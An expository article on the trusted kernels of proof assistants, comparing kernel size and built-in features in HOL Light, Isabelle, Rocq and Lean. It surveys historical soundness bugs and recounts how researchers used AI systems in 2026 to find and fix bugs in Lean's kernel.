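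The largest valid proof file in the Lean Kernel Arena collection, *Test "mathlib"*, holds all of Mathlib in 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines. The official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes of computing time, using 9.9 GB of memory. The fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. Of the 36 checkers, 25 accept the file, while the others wrongly reject it, decline it, crash or run out of time. Outsiders can write a working checker from the file format and the rules, though separately written programs may still share mistakes.

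### Stored proofs and protected theorems compared

LCF-style provers and provers with stored proofs save memory in different ways. HOL Light must perform every step of a calculation as an inference, but it can discard each step afterwards. Lean stores the proof but can leave the calculation out of it. Barendregt and Wiedijk call discarded proofs "ephemeral" and stored proofs "petrified". Paulson says that Coq users have many tricks for keeping their stored proofs small.

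To recheck a HOL Light theorem, you normally rerun its script in HOL Light, including all the searches by its tactics, whereas Lean users can recheck stored proofs without repeating any search. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) did this for a library of proofs about programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The tool leanchecker read the compiled declarations and passed each one through Lean's kernel again. This can expose a declaration that a tactic originally added without the kernel checking it, but it cannot expose a bug in the kernel itself. To find a kernel bug, users need the export file and a different checker.

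Neither design produces a proof that people can easily follow. Paulson therefore argues that users should also write readable scripts that state the intermediate claims, for mathematicians who want assurance that does not depend on computers. A readable proof can also reveal a wrong definition, because a wrong definition can make the steps differ from the expected reasoning.

LCF-style provers can also record proofs, because each call to a kernel function is one inference that the prover can write down. Obua's extension of HOL Light does this. Isabelle has an option that stores the inferences as proof terms, which Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow developed around 2000, but users normally leave it off to save time and memory. Chihani and colleagues also mention OpenTheory, a project that lets different HOL provers share proofs.

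## Why are some kernels larger than others, and does size matter?

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code, and Lean's may have 50 times as many. Much of the difference comes from how they handle data types and recursion. HOL Light constructs lists, trees and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few axioms. Lean's kernel accepts definitions of data types directly, so it needs code to check them.

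### Counting lines

Published line counts for the HOL Light kernel agree fairly well. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives 430, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) gives about 400, including the type system and the functions that build terms. The definitions of types, terms and theorems take up seven of those lines.

The size of Lean's kernel is only an estimate. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users how many lines of code they had to trust. The mathematician Floris van Doorn thought the kernel had about 20,000 lines, but he wasn't sure. He said that it wasn't designed to be as small as possible and that its boundary with the rest of Lean isn't sharp. He estimated that the separately written checkers have 6,000 to 8,000 lines, some of which only print expressions.

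Even for a single program, the line count depends on what you include. According to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, one Lean checker written in Rust has over 1,000 lines in its core file, and over 5,000 if you include the modules that file imports. Programming languages also differ in how many lines they need for the same task, so comparing what the kernels contain is more informative. The table includes Metamath Zero, Mario Carneiro's deliberately minimal system.

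| System | Built into the kernel |
|---|---|
| Metamath Zero | Substitution and definitions; users supply even the rules of logic as axioms |
| HOL Light | Ten rules about functions and equality; definitions of constants and types |
| HOL4 | The same logic, with more rules programmed directly for speed |
| Isabelle | A small general logic, in which Isabelle/HOL states its axioms |
| Rocq | Dependent types, universe levels, inductive types, recursive functions, modules, fast arithmetic |
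| Lean | Dependent types, universe levels, inductive types with recursors, fast arithmetic |

### What the larger kernels have to check

An inductive type is a data type defined by its constructors. The natural numbers have two: 0 is a natural number, and if n is one, so is n + 1. From such a definition, Lean's kernel generates a recursor, a function that serves both for proofs by induction and for definitions by recursion. The user supplies a value z for 0 and a function s for the step from n to n + 1. The recursor then follows two rules:

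```
rec z s 0       = z
rec z s (n + 1) = s n (rec z s n)
```

The kernel uses these rules when it computes, so an error in them could make it treat different numbers as equal.

The kernel also has to reject some definitions. Suppose a type Bad has a single constructor, mk, which takes a function from Bad to False and returns an element of Bad. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Every element b of Bad contains a function from Bad to False. Applying that function to b itself gives a proof of False.
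2. Step 1 turns any element of Bad into a proof of False, so it defines a function f from Bad to False.
3. Then mk f is an element of Bad, and f (mk f) is a proof of False.

The kernel prevents this by checking strict positivity: a constructor may not take a function whose input involves the type being defined.

Inductive propositions need a further restriction, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. You can prove "True or True" from the left side or from the right. If the recursor for "or" could return numbers, it could return 0 for the left proof and 1 for the right one. The two proofs count as equal, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore lets this recursor return only proofs.

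Other features need their own checks:

- A mutual definition introduces several inductive types that refer to one another. The kernel has to check positivity across the whole group and generate recursors that cover all of it.
- A nested definition uses the new type inside another type's parameters, as in a tree that stores a list of trees. The kernel has to check those parameters as well as the constructors.
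- Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly. Its guard checker has to confirm that every recursive call is on a smaller part of the input. Without that check, a function could "prove" False by calling itself forever. Lean translates recursive functions into recursors before they reach the kernel.
- Universe levels prevent a type from containing itself, which would lead to a paradox that Jean-Yves Girard found in 1972. The kernel has to compare expressions such as max(u, v + 1) for all values of u and v.
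- Rocq also has modules in its kernel. The kernel has to check that a module supplies everything its interface lists, with matching types.
- Fast arithmetic has to give exactly the same results as the definitions it replaces. If it returned a different number even once, the kernel could equate two different numbers.

### Paulson's case for construction

Paulson argued in July 2026 that most of this should not be in the kernel. He quoted Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1919 that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". In Paulson's view, Lean and Rocq postulate inductive types and recursion, while HOL systems and set theory construct them.

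Take the set of even numbers, defined by two clauses: 0 is even, and if n is even, so is n + 2. A HOL system turns these clauses into an operation on sets:

F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n is in X}

Enlarging X can only enlarge F(X), so F is monotone. The even numbers are then the intersection of all sets X that contain F(X). Induction follows because any set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2 is one of the sets in the intersection, so it contains every even number. The prover derives all this with its existing rules.

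Recursive data types come from similar constructions. To define a recursive function, the system starts with a well-founded relation, one without infinite descending chains, such as "less than" on the natural numbers. It then proves by induction along this relation that a function satisfying the desired equations exists.

The type Bad shows why this is safer. Enlarging X does not enlarge the set of functions from X to False, so the operation isn't monotone. A HOL system would need a proof of monotonicity, which doesn't exist. If the programmer of the data type package forgot to check positivity, the package would fail with an error, whereas the same oversight in Lean's kernel would make False provable.

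In the 1980s, Paulson built a system of recursive functions inside Martin-Löf type theory, a forerunner of the logics of Rocq and Lean, without extending the theory. He admits that this kind of work is "like breaking rocks". Other researchers simply added a general form of recursion to the theory. Years later, he saw his own paper wrongly cited for adding recursion.

Paulson writes that definitions made this way cannot lead to contradictions, but that depends on the kernel's own rules for definitions. The original HOL system had very few features, but its definition rules were unsound until Saaltink and Jones noticed the problem. Paulson also concedes that Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, though "definitely far fewer than certain other systems".

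### Why Lean and Rocq build these features in

Lean could also work with fewer built-in types. Johnson (2022), in *Inductive constructions*, rebuilt the types in one of Lean's core files from three types and asked why the kernel needed general support for inductive types. Carneiro replied that eight were enough to build all inductive types. The main one is the W-type, whose elements are trees in which each node's label determines how many children it has. For example, a natural number is a chain of nodes labelled "successor", each with one child, ending in a childless node labelled "zero".

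Carneiro also found problems with Johnson's simpler versions. Some lacked the right definitional equalities, which are those the kernel can confirm by computation alone. "And" and "or" needed the law of excluded middle, and with Johnson's Boolean values, a function defined by cases could no longer run as a program. Carneiro said the W-type construction keeps the definitional equalities. But another user objected that if you trust the kernel's code for even a few inductive types, you have already taken on the burden of the general theory. The translation would also make error messages harder to understand, because the kernel would check different definitions from those the user wrote.

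Losing definitional equalities makes proofs longer. If the recursor's rules were only theorems, even a proof of 2 + 3 = 5 would need to apply one at every step, as it does in HOL systems. Paulson is content with that, but it is slower, and many users of Rocq and Lean want to run their definitions as programs.

Lean 3 translated mutual and nested types outside the kernel. In the discussion that followed Breitner (2024) in *kernel extension*, Carneiro called that translation "both buggy and incomplete". Arthur Adjedj, who has worked on Lean's kernel, tried the translation on a tree whose nodes store functions that return lists of trees, and it seemed to run forever. He thought Lean's developers had dropped such translations mainly because they were slow.

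Building a feature into the kernel does not always make it more convenient. Lean users can't define a type that stores itself in an RBMap, a standard lookup table, because such a type fails the positivity check. Adjedj (2023), in *more flexible nested inductives*, wanted to let users mark such types as safe, but Carneiro answered that this was hard because the check is in the kernel. Lamiaux, Forster and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Inductive Types*, judge both Lean and Rocq unsatisfactory because Lean rejects many practical definitions and Rocq accepts some without a usable induction principle.

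### Trees with lists of subtrees

Consider a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Tree occurs inside the parameter of List, so this is a nested type. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, had assumed that Lean simplified such definitions before the kernel saw them. When he read the code, he found that the kernel does it itself:

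1. It makes a copy of List in which the elements are trees, called ListTree here, and uses it in place of List Tree. The result is an ordinary mutual definition of two types. A Tree is a node that holds a ListTree, and a ListTree is either empty or a Tree followed by another ListTree.
2. It checks positivity and universe levels for the two types and generates their recursors.
3. It writes List Tree back wherever ListTree occurs in the results, so nobody outside the kernel ever sees the copy.

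The recursor covers a property P of trees and a property Q of lists of trees. To prove P for every tree, the user has to show three things:

- If Q holds for a list, then P holds for the node with that list.
- Q holds for the empty list.
- If P holds for a tree and Q for a list, then Q holds for the list with that tree added in front.

Functions follow the same pattern. The size of a tree is 1 plus the size of its list of subtrees. The size of an empty list is 0, and each tree in a list adds its own size. A tree with two childless subtrees has size 1 + (1 + 1 + 0) = 3.

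Carneiro simplifies the mutual definition further by replacing the two types with a single family, indexed by a label that is either "Tree" or "ListTree". Each constructor's type then specifies the label of its result.

None of this is deep mathematics, but there are many details to get right. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a parameter that disappeared in step 1 before the kernel had checked it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) thinks people exaggerated their doubts about the theory of nested types. He always found the theory plausible and saw the risk in the "hairy bookkeeping".

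In August 2026 Breitner, who works on Lean's development team, released lean-inductive-models, a tool that moves this bookkeeping out of the kernel. The tool can use five basic types (equality, quotients, a type with one element, pairs and the natural numbers) to construct any inductive type that Lean allows. It also constructs the type's recursor and proves the recursor's rules as ordinary Lean theorems. In the example, one theorem states what the recursor returns for a node with a given list. If the tool made a bookkeeping error, the kernel would reject the faulty proof.

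This is Paulson's honest toil, done within Lean's type theory. But the tool only guarantees that the rules hold as provable equalities, whereas existing Lean proofs rely on the kernel to apply them by computation. Breitner therefore offers it mainly to people who write verified checkers and need to justify each rule.

Removing nested types from the official kernel would be harder. In 2024 Breitner proposed that the kernel accept the mutual definition first and replace ListTree with List Tree afterwards. Carneiro said he would "love to see nested inductives removed from the kernel", but he warned that adding definitional equalities later could make the kernel's computations loop forever.

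### The Kernel Logic Renovation

After the bugs of summer 2026, Lean's developers began to change the logic itself. Breitner says their plan, the Kernel Logic Renovation, aims to make checkers easier to write. De Moura reports that Adjedj had submitted several of the changes by mid-October. Breitner was reviewing them and making the same changes to con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof of its consistency. He also had to update that proof for each change, which should reveal any change that makes the logic unsound.

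Adjedj is also working on even simpler kernels for Lean. De Moura hopes these will make it easier to confirm that the kernel's specification is right.

### Lines or features?

The number of built-in features seems to predict soundness bugs better than the number of lines, although the two usually grow together. The best evidence is Lean's history. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added nested types, arithmetic with large numbers and built-in projections, which extract a component from a structure. These additions brought soundness bugs. Lean 3's faulty translation of nested types had annoyed users, but it was outside the kernel and never led to a proof of False. The comparison is not quite fair to Lean 4, which faced AI systems that were much better at finding bugs.

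Nanoda has the same features as Lean's kernel and, by van Doorn's estimate, is less than half its size. Being smaller did not make it sound: the version that accepted the Collatz file also had a soundness bug, which de Moura traces to a missing check on projections.

People who test checkers concentrate on the same features. In one group of tests on the Lean Kernel Arena, 26 of the 37 invalid proofs have names that refer to inductive types, constructors, recursors or projections. This partly reflects which features the test writers chose to target.

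A count of features is still crude, as the unsound definition rules of the original HOL system show. A better measure would be the number of conditions a kernel must enforce to keep False unprovable. HOL Light has some, such as the check on free variables in the rule ABS. Lean needs similar checks on variables, and it must also check positivity, universe levels and the parameters of nested types, and restrict recursors.

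Two people who knew Lean's kernel well made a good prediction on this basis, 21 months before the Collatz file appeared. In October 2024, Breitner wrote that if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up, the handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list. Adjedj agreed and pointed out that the kernel never type-checked the recursors it generated.

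## Which soundness bugs did people find before AI systems joined the search?

Before 2026, people had found soundness bugs in HOL systems, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Rocq has the longest list, with 49 critical bugs fixed by 2024. Users seldom hit such a bug by accident, and the developers' records and discussions mention no published theorem that turned out to be false because of one. However, Harrison recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, and people later traced the supposed solution to a bug in the prover.

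The bugs have three kinds of cause:

- A design flaw is a mistake in the logic itself. Even a perfect implementation of the rules would accept a proof of False.
- An implementation bug is a mistake in the program. The rules are right, but the code does not follow them.
- An extension flaw comes with a later feature. The system was sound without the feature, but the old checks do not cover it.

Harrison distinguishes errors in the logic from errors in the implementation, but notes that an error can be hard to classify if nobody has specified the logic rigorously.

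### A type that depends on itself

An extension flaw in Isabelle meant that harmless-looking definitions could produce a contradiction. Most HOL systems allow only one definition per constant, but Isabelle allows overloading, in which a constant has separate definitions for different types. For example, + can mean one thing for whole numbers and another for matrices.

Users can add these definitions at any time, so a type may depend on a constant that is still partly undefined. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2019) gives the example of red-black trees, a kind of search tree. The type's definition uses ≤ to require that the entries be in order, and other users may later define ≤ for their own types.

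The same freedom let users define a type and a constant in terms of each other. Kunčar and Popescu's example has three steps:

1. Declare a constant c whose value is True or False, but do not define it yet.
2. Define a new type T from the set {True, c}. Isabelle asks for a proof that the set is not empty, which is easy because it contains True.
3. Define c as the statement "T does not have exactly one element".

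Now c has to be either true or false:

- If c is true, the set is {True, True}, which has one element. T therefore has exactly one element, so c is false.
- If c is false, the set is {True, False}, which has two elements. T therefore does not have exactly one element, so c is true.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, and Isabelle accepted a proof of False. The definitions work like the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), except that c refers to itself through a type.

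Isabelle already checked for circular definitions. It kept a graph of dependencies between constants and rejected any definition that created a cycle. But the graph did not include types, so the check could not detect that c and T depended on each other. Kunčar and Popescu's fix adds types to the graph, so Isabelle finds the cycle at step 3 and rejects the definition of c.

The repair needed very little new code because the graph was general enough to hold types, according to the patch's web page, which is also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*. The patch's developers built all of Isabelle and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, and saw no slowdown.

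### Why earlier analyses missed it

Isabelle's developers had been studying the safety of overloading since 1997, when Makarius Wenzel sketched a proof that overloaded definitions could not introduce contradictions. Paulson and colleagues explain that he analysed an idealized version of Isabelle, which the real system only partly matched, and that his proof did not cover the mixing of overloaded constants with type definitions.

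Some years later, Steven Obua discovered that the real system barely checked overloading at all. Isabelle2005 accepted a constant c with two definitions, one for lists and one for pairs of a list and an element. The value of c for a list was the opposite of its value for the pair made of the list's tail and its first element. The value for a pair was the value for the list you get by putting the element back in front. For a list with the single element x, this gives:

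c([x]) = not c([], x) = not c([x])

So c([x]) equals its own negation. Obua wrote an extension that checked whether unfolding such definitions ever ends, but his proof sketch also overlooked loops through types. Wenzel then built a simpler check into the kernel, starting with Isabelle2007, but it also ignored types. Kunčar and Popescu discovered the gap in 2014. They also found an unrelated error in the check that led to a contradiction without any new types. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, checked the consistency argument by machine and repaired two small mistakes in it.

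The fix did not reach users until Isabelle2016, partly because the developers disagreed about whether there was a bug. On the mailing list in September 2015, Makarius Wenzel pointed out that Isabelle's manual described type definitions as axiomatic, which made users responsible for avoiding such loops. He considered the patch a new feature and saw no reason to hurry. Tobias Nipkow replied that nobody wanted or needed these loops, that the patch had been available for a year, and that even certification agencies were worried. Ramana Kumar, who published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture 11 years later, had just shown his colleagues a proof of False in Isabelle2015 that produced no warnings.

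Isabelle also had an implementation bug in which the kernel's use of multithreading (running several tasks at once) caused a soundness problem. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021) mentions the problem and cites a December 2016 message to the developers' mailing list.

### Variable names in HOL systems

The best-known design flaw in the HOL family is a missing condition on type variables, which Saaltink and Jones noticed in the original system. Harrison wrote in 2006 that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and other versions of HOL had involved renaming variables.

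One way for names to clash is specific to typed logics. In HOL, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. Take the function λx. x in which the first x is a truth value and the second x has type α. Since these are different variables, the function ignores its argument and always returns the same thing. The following equation is therefore a theorem:

(λx. x) True = (λx. x) False

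Suppose a user applies the rule INST_TYPE to replace α with the type of truth values. If the kernel does this naively, the two variables become the same, and the function returns its argument. The equation then simplifies to True = False. HOL Light's kernel avoids this clash, too, by renaming the function's argument.

Matthias Schmalz asked Isabelle's users how reliable their prover was. Mark Adams, who wrote the HOL prover HOL Zero, replied in January 2012 that most HOL systems, and perhaps all, had at some stage had errors in substitution or similar operations. Some unsoundnesses had come to light in the 1990s. He thought few such errors were left, because people used the kernels so much.

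Adams was more worried about the code around the inference rules. He said he could prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of ML and leave no trace in the system's state. He wrote HOL Zero to try to close such gaps, and offered $100 to anyone who found a new weakness related to soundness. The project's website lists every weakness found, including those he found himself. He asked the developers of other provers to publish similar lists.

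Some of the weaknesses that concerned Adams were far-fetched. In the 2015 debate, he noted that HOL Light's function for defining new types counts type variables with an ordinary machine integer. On a 32-bit system, a theorem with 2³⁰ type variables would make the count overflow, and the kernel would return a wrong theorem. He conceded that this was almost impossible in practice. HOL Zero prevents the overflow by using integers of unlimited size, which took 14 extra lines of code.

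### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers keep a public list of the kind Adams wanted. The list, *critical-bugs.md*, covers stable releases of Coq since version 8.0 (2004). The copy in version 8.20 (2024) has 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. The table sorts the fixed bugs by the part of the system they affected.

| Part of the system | Fixed bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled evaluation | 16 | Mixed up constructors in types with more than 256 of them |
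| Universe levels | 8 | Simplified the level Set + 2 to Set + 1 |
| Guard checker | 5 | Did not check some arguments of projections for unsafe recursion |
| Modules | 5 | Left some universe constraints out of compiled files |
| Axioms in libraries | 4 | Misdescribed a comparison of floating-point numbers |
| Evaluation in general | 4 | Multiplied large numbers wrongly on 32-bit computers |
| Other typing rules | 4 | Omitted a substitution in a local definition |
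| Other | 3 | Failed to report unsafe settings behind a theorem |

The full list of critical bugs in Rocq averages almost 2.5 a year over two decades. Without the bugs in compiled evaluation, library axioms and the "other" row, 26 remain, or 1.3 a year. People often quote a rate of about one a year, which is roughly right for the core of the kernel but too low for everything that can make Rocq accept a proof of False.

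A third of the bugs on the list, 16 in all, involve compiled evaluation. Rocq can evaluate an expression step by step or compile it first, either to bytecode for a virtual machine or to machine code by way of OCaml. Compiling is faster, but any error in the compiled code can become an error in the logic. If the virtual machine confuses two constructors, the kernel accepts a proof that they are equal. Rocq can also prove that different constructors are never equal, and the two theorems together give False. One such bug, which affected types with more than 256 constructors, lasted for about eight years, until 2015. None of the 16 bugs affects coqchk, Rocq's own program for rechecking compiled files, because it has no compiled evaluation.

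A single extension led to four entries in the list. On May 23, 2006, a developer added template polymorphism, which lets one definition of a data type, such as lists, serve at several universe levels. The new code did not keep track of all the constraints on those levels:

1. In October 2011, the developers fixed the case of two parameters at the same level.
2. In January 2014, they fixed an indexing error in the code that decides what a recursor may return.
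3. In August 2019, they fixed a more general form of the 2011 bug, after Gaëtan Gilbert and others had found further ways to create constraints that the kernel lost.
4. In November 2019, they fixed another variant, which the August fix had missed.

The most alarming entry is a clash between the guard checker and propositional extensionality, an axiom that makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Mathematicians find this axiom natural, and one of Rocq's own libraries had assumed it since version 6.1. The guard checker, which has to confirm that every recursive call is on something smaller, still counted a proof as smaller after the user had converted it into a proof of an equal proposition. With the axiom, this conversion could produce something as large as the original, so that the recursion never ended. Kunčar and Popescu write that nobody noticed for 17 years. The developers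 fixed the problem in 2014 by making the guard checker stricter. They describe the problem as an incompatibility discovered late, since Rocq without the axiom was not affected.

Kunčar and Popescu point out that this flaw and the one in Isabelle both came from errors in termination checkers, which are supposed to rule out endless unfolding. They report similar problems in Agda, a relative of Rocq. The first version of a recursion feature in Dafny, a program verifier, was also inconsistent.

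Most of the people who found Rocq's bugs were experts who knew its code. Gilbert, one of the developers, found or helped find 10 of the 49. Several discoveries began with a less serious problem. For example, Pierre-Marie Pédrot was investigating why Rocq refused to treat certain expressions as equal when he found an error that could also make it treat different expressions as equal.

The six unfixed bugs are hard to trigger by accident. Four require enormous expressions, unsafe tactics, a plugin or a specially crafted file. The other two affect Print Assumptions, the command that lists the axioms and unsafe settings a theorem depends on. It can omit some of the settings, but coqchk rejects the resulting files.

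### Lean before 2026

Lean's list of soundness bugs is much shorter. The bugs came with the features that Lean 4 added to Lean 3's kernel, so most are extension flaws, like the one in Isabelle.

This does not make Lean safer than Rocq. Rocq is almost 30 years older, and its list includes bugs that took a decade or more to find. When AI systems began searching Lean's kernel for bugs in 2026, they quickly found more.

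### Did a bug ever spoil a published result?

Paulson said in the 2012 discussion that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. In a 2006 talk, Harrison similarly called it unlikely that a prover bug would produce an apparent proof of a real result. The announcement he mentions elsewhere is an exception, but he doesn't name the prover or the open problem, so it is hard to tell how far the claim spread before someone found the error.

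Existing proofs provide better evidence than experts' memories. When developers fix a soundness bug, users eventually recompile their proofs with the corrected version, and any proof that depended on the bug should fail. For the Isabelle flaw, Kunčar searched directly for circular definitions. According to Nipkow, Isabelle's own libraries and the Archive of Formal Proofs contained none, intentional or accidental. So although the flaw had survived years of expert analysis, it had not affected any proof in the main public collection.

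It is harder to say how often honest users ran into a bug without noticing. Wenzel remembered when Isabelle failed occasionally in everyday use, so experienced users knew what to expect. By 2015, he said, failures had become so rare that people believed the system was unbreakable. Rocq's developers rate the risk of each bug. They thought users could trigger about 15 of the 49 by accident, at least if they used a particular feature. They called the multiplication error critical because it made every calculation with a certain large-number library wrong on 32-bit machines.

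At least one Rocq bug seems to have turned up during ordinary use. In 2014 Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on the Mathematical Components library, a large collection of formal proofs in algebra, and found that Rocq was not saving some universe constraints when it compiled files. The developers noted that someone could exploit the bug by mistake. They did not report that any theorem in the library was wrong.

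These records have gaps. Rocq's list gives each bug's cause, the versions affected and usually the finder, but not the theorems that relied on the bug. Companies do not publish all their proofs, and nobody recompiles an abandoned project. A faulty proof of a true theorem is also easy to overlook, because nothing ever contradicts the result. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, complains that there is no accepted process for checking formalized proofs and that few people are concerned about this. The absence of known cases is good evidence that soundness bugs rarely spoiled serious work, but nobody has searched thoroughly enough to say that it never happened. Paulson acknowledged in July 2026 that "a new and monstrous bug" might turn up in Isabelle the next day.

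The record also comes almost entirely from people who wanted their theorems to be true. Tjark Weber warned in the 2015 debate that proof assistants had developed among users who acted in good faith. If a stranger sent you an Isabelle file that supposedly proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he said, no machine could decide whether it did, because the file could contain programs that changed how Isabelle behaved. Adams had made a similar point to Paulson three years earlier. He expected that companies would one day outsource proofs to contractors, and that some contractors under commercial pressure would exploit soundness bugs. He compared people who dismissed this risk to those who had dismissed computer security in the 1970s and 1980s.

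## What happened when AI systems searched the kernels for bugs in 2026?

Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for seven soundness bugs in the official kernel and an eighth in the runtime system beneath it. AI systems helped find all eight. By comparison, Rocq's developers fixed 49 critical bugs in about 20 years. The Lean bugs probably didn't affect any proofs written in good faith, because triggering any of them takes a deliberately constructed input.

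### First finds in spring

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin gathered tips from experts and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in four checkers. The search used about 72 hours of computing time.

| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

If each of the seven proofs used a different bug, Claude found as many bugs in Rocq as its developers had fixed in three average years. These counts can't be used to rank the four programs, because Claude got better hints for some than for others. Claude found no bugs in Lean's kernel, but it missed the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which was already there.

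In April, Kiran Gopinathan found an error below the kernel, in Lean's runtime. Over a weekend, he had a Claude agent test a Lean version of the compression library zlib that came with a correctness proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing the program, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs, exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

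### A leftover variable

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's kernel bugs with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released the fix on July 22, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

The bug involved free variables. The kernel replaces a function's argument with a fresh free variable that has no meaning outside the function, so a finished declaration must not contain one. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems, but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean never unfolds in later computations. The fix extends the rule to opaque declarations.

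To exploit the bug, an attacker needs a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file and that can build declarations directly. Lean's developers did not consider this a new danger, because a metaprogram that shares a process with the kernel already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, such as changing Lean's memory. For proofs from untrusted sources, the developers recommend Comparator, a tool that runs the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the finished declarations to a file and has them checked separately. Hulin's bug did not affect Comparator.

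### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug did affect it. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file containing a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The file had none of the usual signs of an incomplete proof. It did not contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms.

Kumar was launching a company that uses Candle, a prover with a machine-checked correctness proof he had helped write. The blog post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, signed by Max and Thomas, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch. Anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could tell that the disproof relied on a cheat. On July 28 Gopinathan figured out how the cheat worked, reduced the file to a small proof of False, and reported the bug.

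The kernel had failed to check part of a nested type. Its usual method, which checks a temporary copy of the outer type, goes wrong if that type has a phantom parameter, one that its constructors' fields never mention. Imagine a type Box with two parameters: the type of its contents, and a number that serves only as a label. Suppose someone defines a tree in which each node holds a Box of trees with the label e:

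1. The kernel copies Box for trees. The copy's constructor takes a tree and does not mention the label, so e disappears.
2. The kernel type-checks the copy and finds no error.
3. It writes the original Box back into the result, including e, which it has never checked.

If e breaks the typing rules, the kernel has accepted an ill-typed expression that an attacker can use to derive False. The fix makes the kernel type-check the arguments of phantom parameters too. De Moura classifies the error as an implementation bug because Lean's rules never allowed ill-typed arguments.

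Lean's front end, which translates the user's text into expressions for the kernel, checks e and would reject this definition in ordinary Lean code. Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send the declaration straight to the kernel.

### Why nanoda accepted the file

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the label, but the label contained a projection. A projection includes the name of the structure's type, and the checker has to check that the value has that type. Nanoda did not verify the name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug independently, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Only a version of nanoda from before the fix accepted the file.

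So the disproof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never checked and that the old version of nanoda checked but wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, though he can't rule out that his AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested instead that the timing was due to models strong enough to find such bugs having just become available.

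The practical lesson for people who use several checkers was to keep all of them up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends this to anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs.

### The repair and the publicity

De Moura had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

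Some users suggested restricting metaprograms to prevent this kind of attack. De Moura called the idea misguided because the front end is untrusted by design and an attacker can bypass it by writing Lean's compiled files directly. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad declarations on its own.

On August 2, Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned a security mailing list that no stable version of Lean contained the fix, although a stable version with the fix had been released five days earlier. He had built a demonstration that proved 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0. leanchecker also accepted the proof, because it reruns the same kernel.

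Brossard treated the bug as an ordinary software vulnerability and rated its severity at 7.1 out of 10. He pointed out that companies use formal proofs to certify security products and aircraft software, and he advised them to recheck existing proofs with the repaired kernel. He also complained that Lean had no private channel for reporting such flaws. On August 20, the security company VulnCheck published an official vulnerability record, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), which rated the severity at 6.8 on a newer version of the scale. The record lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected, as well as the first preview of 4.33.0, so some users with a higher-numbered version were still exposed.

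De Moura did not expect this bug to be the last. Brossard quotes him as saying: "This is going to keep happening."

### OpenAI joins the search

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The system found further programming mistakes, which led to six changes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of these mistakes, and, as before, exploiting them required a metaprogram.

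Version 4.33.0, released on August 10, combined the six changes with the two July fixes and some extra safeguards. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 kernel entries and labels each by its effect on soundness. The most serious bugs can still be exploited after export to a file, so Comparator can accept an invalid proof unless the user adds another checker such as nanoda. The others can be exploited only if the attacker's code runs in the same process as the kernel.

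| Effect | Entries | What was wrong, or what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug that reaches exported proofs | 2 | Unchecked arguments of phantom parameters; universe levels that the kernel did not recognize as possibly belonging to propositions |
| Soundness bug in the same process only | 3 | Free variables in opaque declarations; an error in the module system; user-chosen names that could clash with the kernel's copies of nested types |
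| Possible soundness bug in the same process only | 1 | Other missing checks for free variables |
| No known soundness bug | 2 | Inconsistent universe parameters in some recursive definitions; too little simplification of universe levels in inductive types |
| Hardening | 4 | Stricter checks on nested types, projections, local variables and other internal assumptions |

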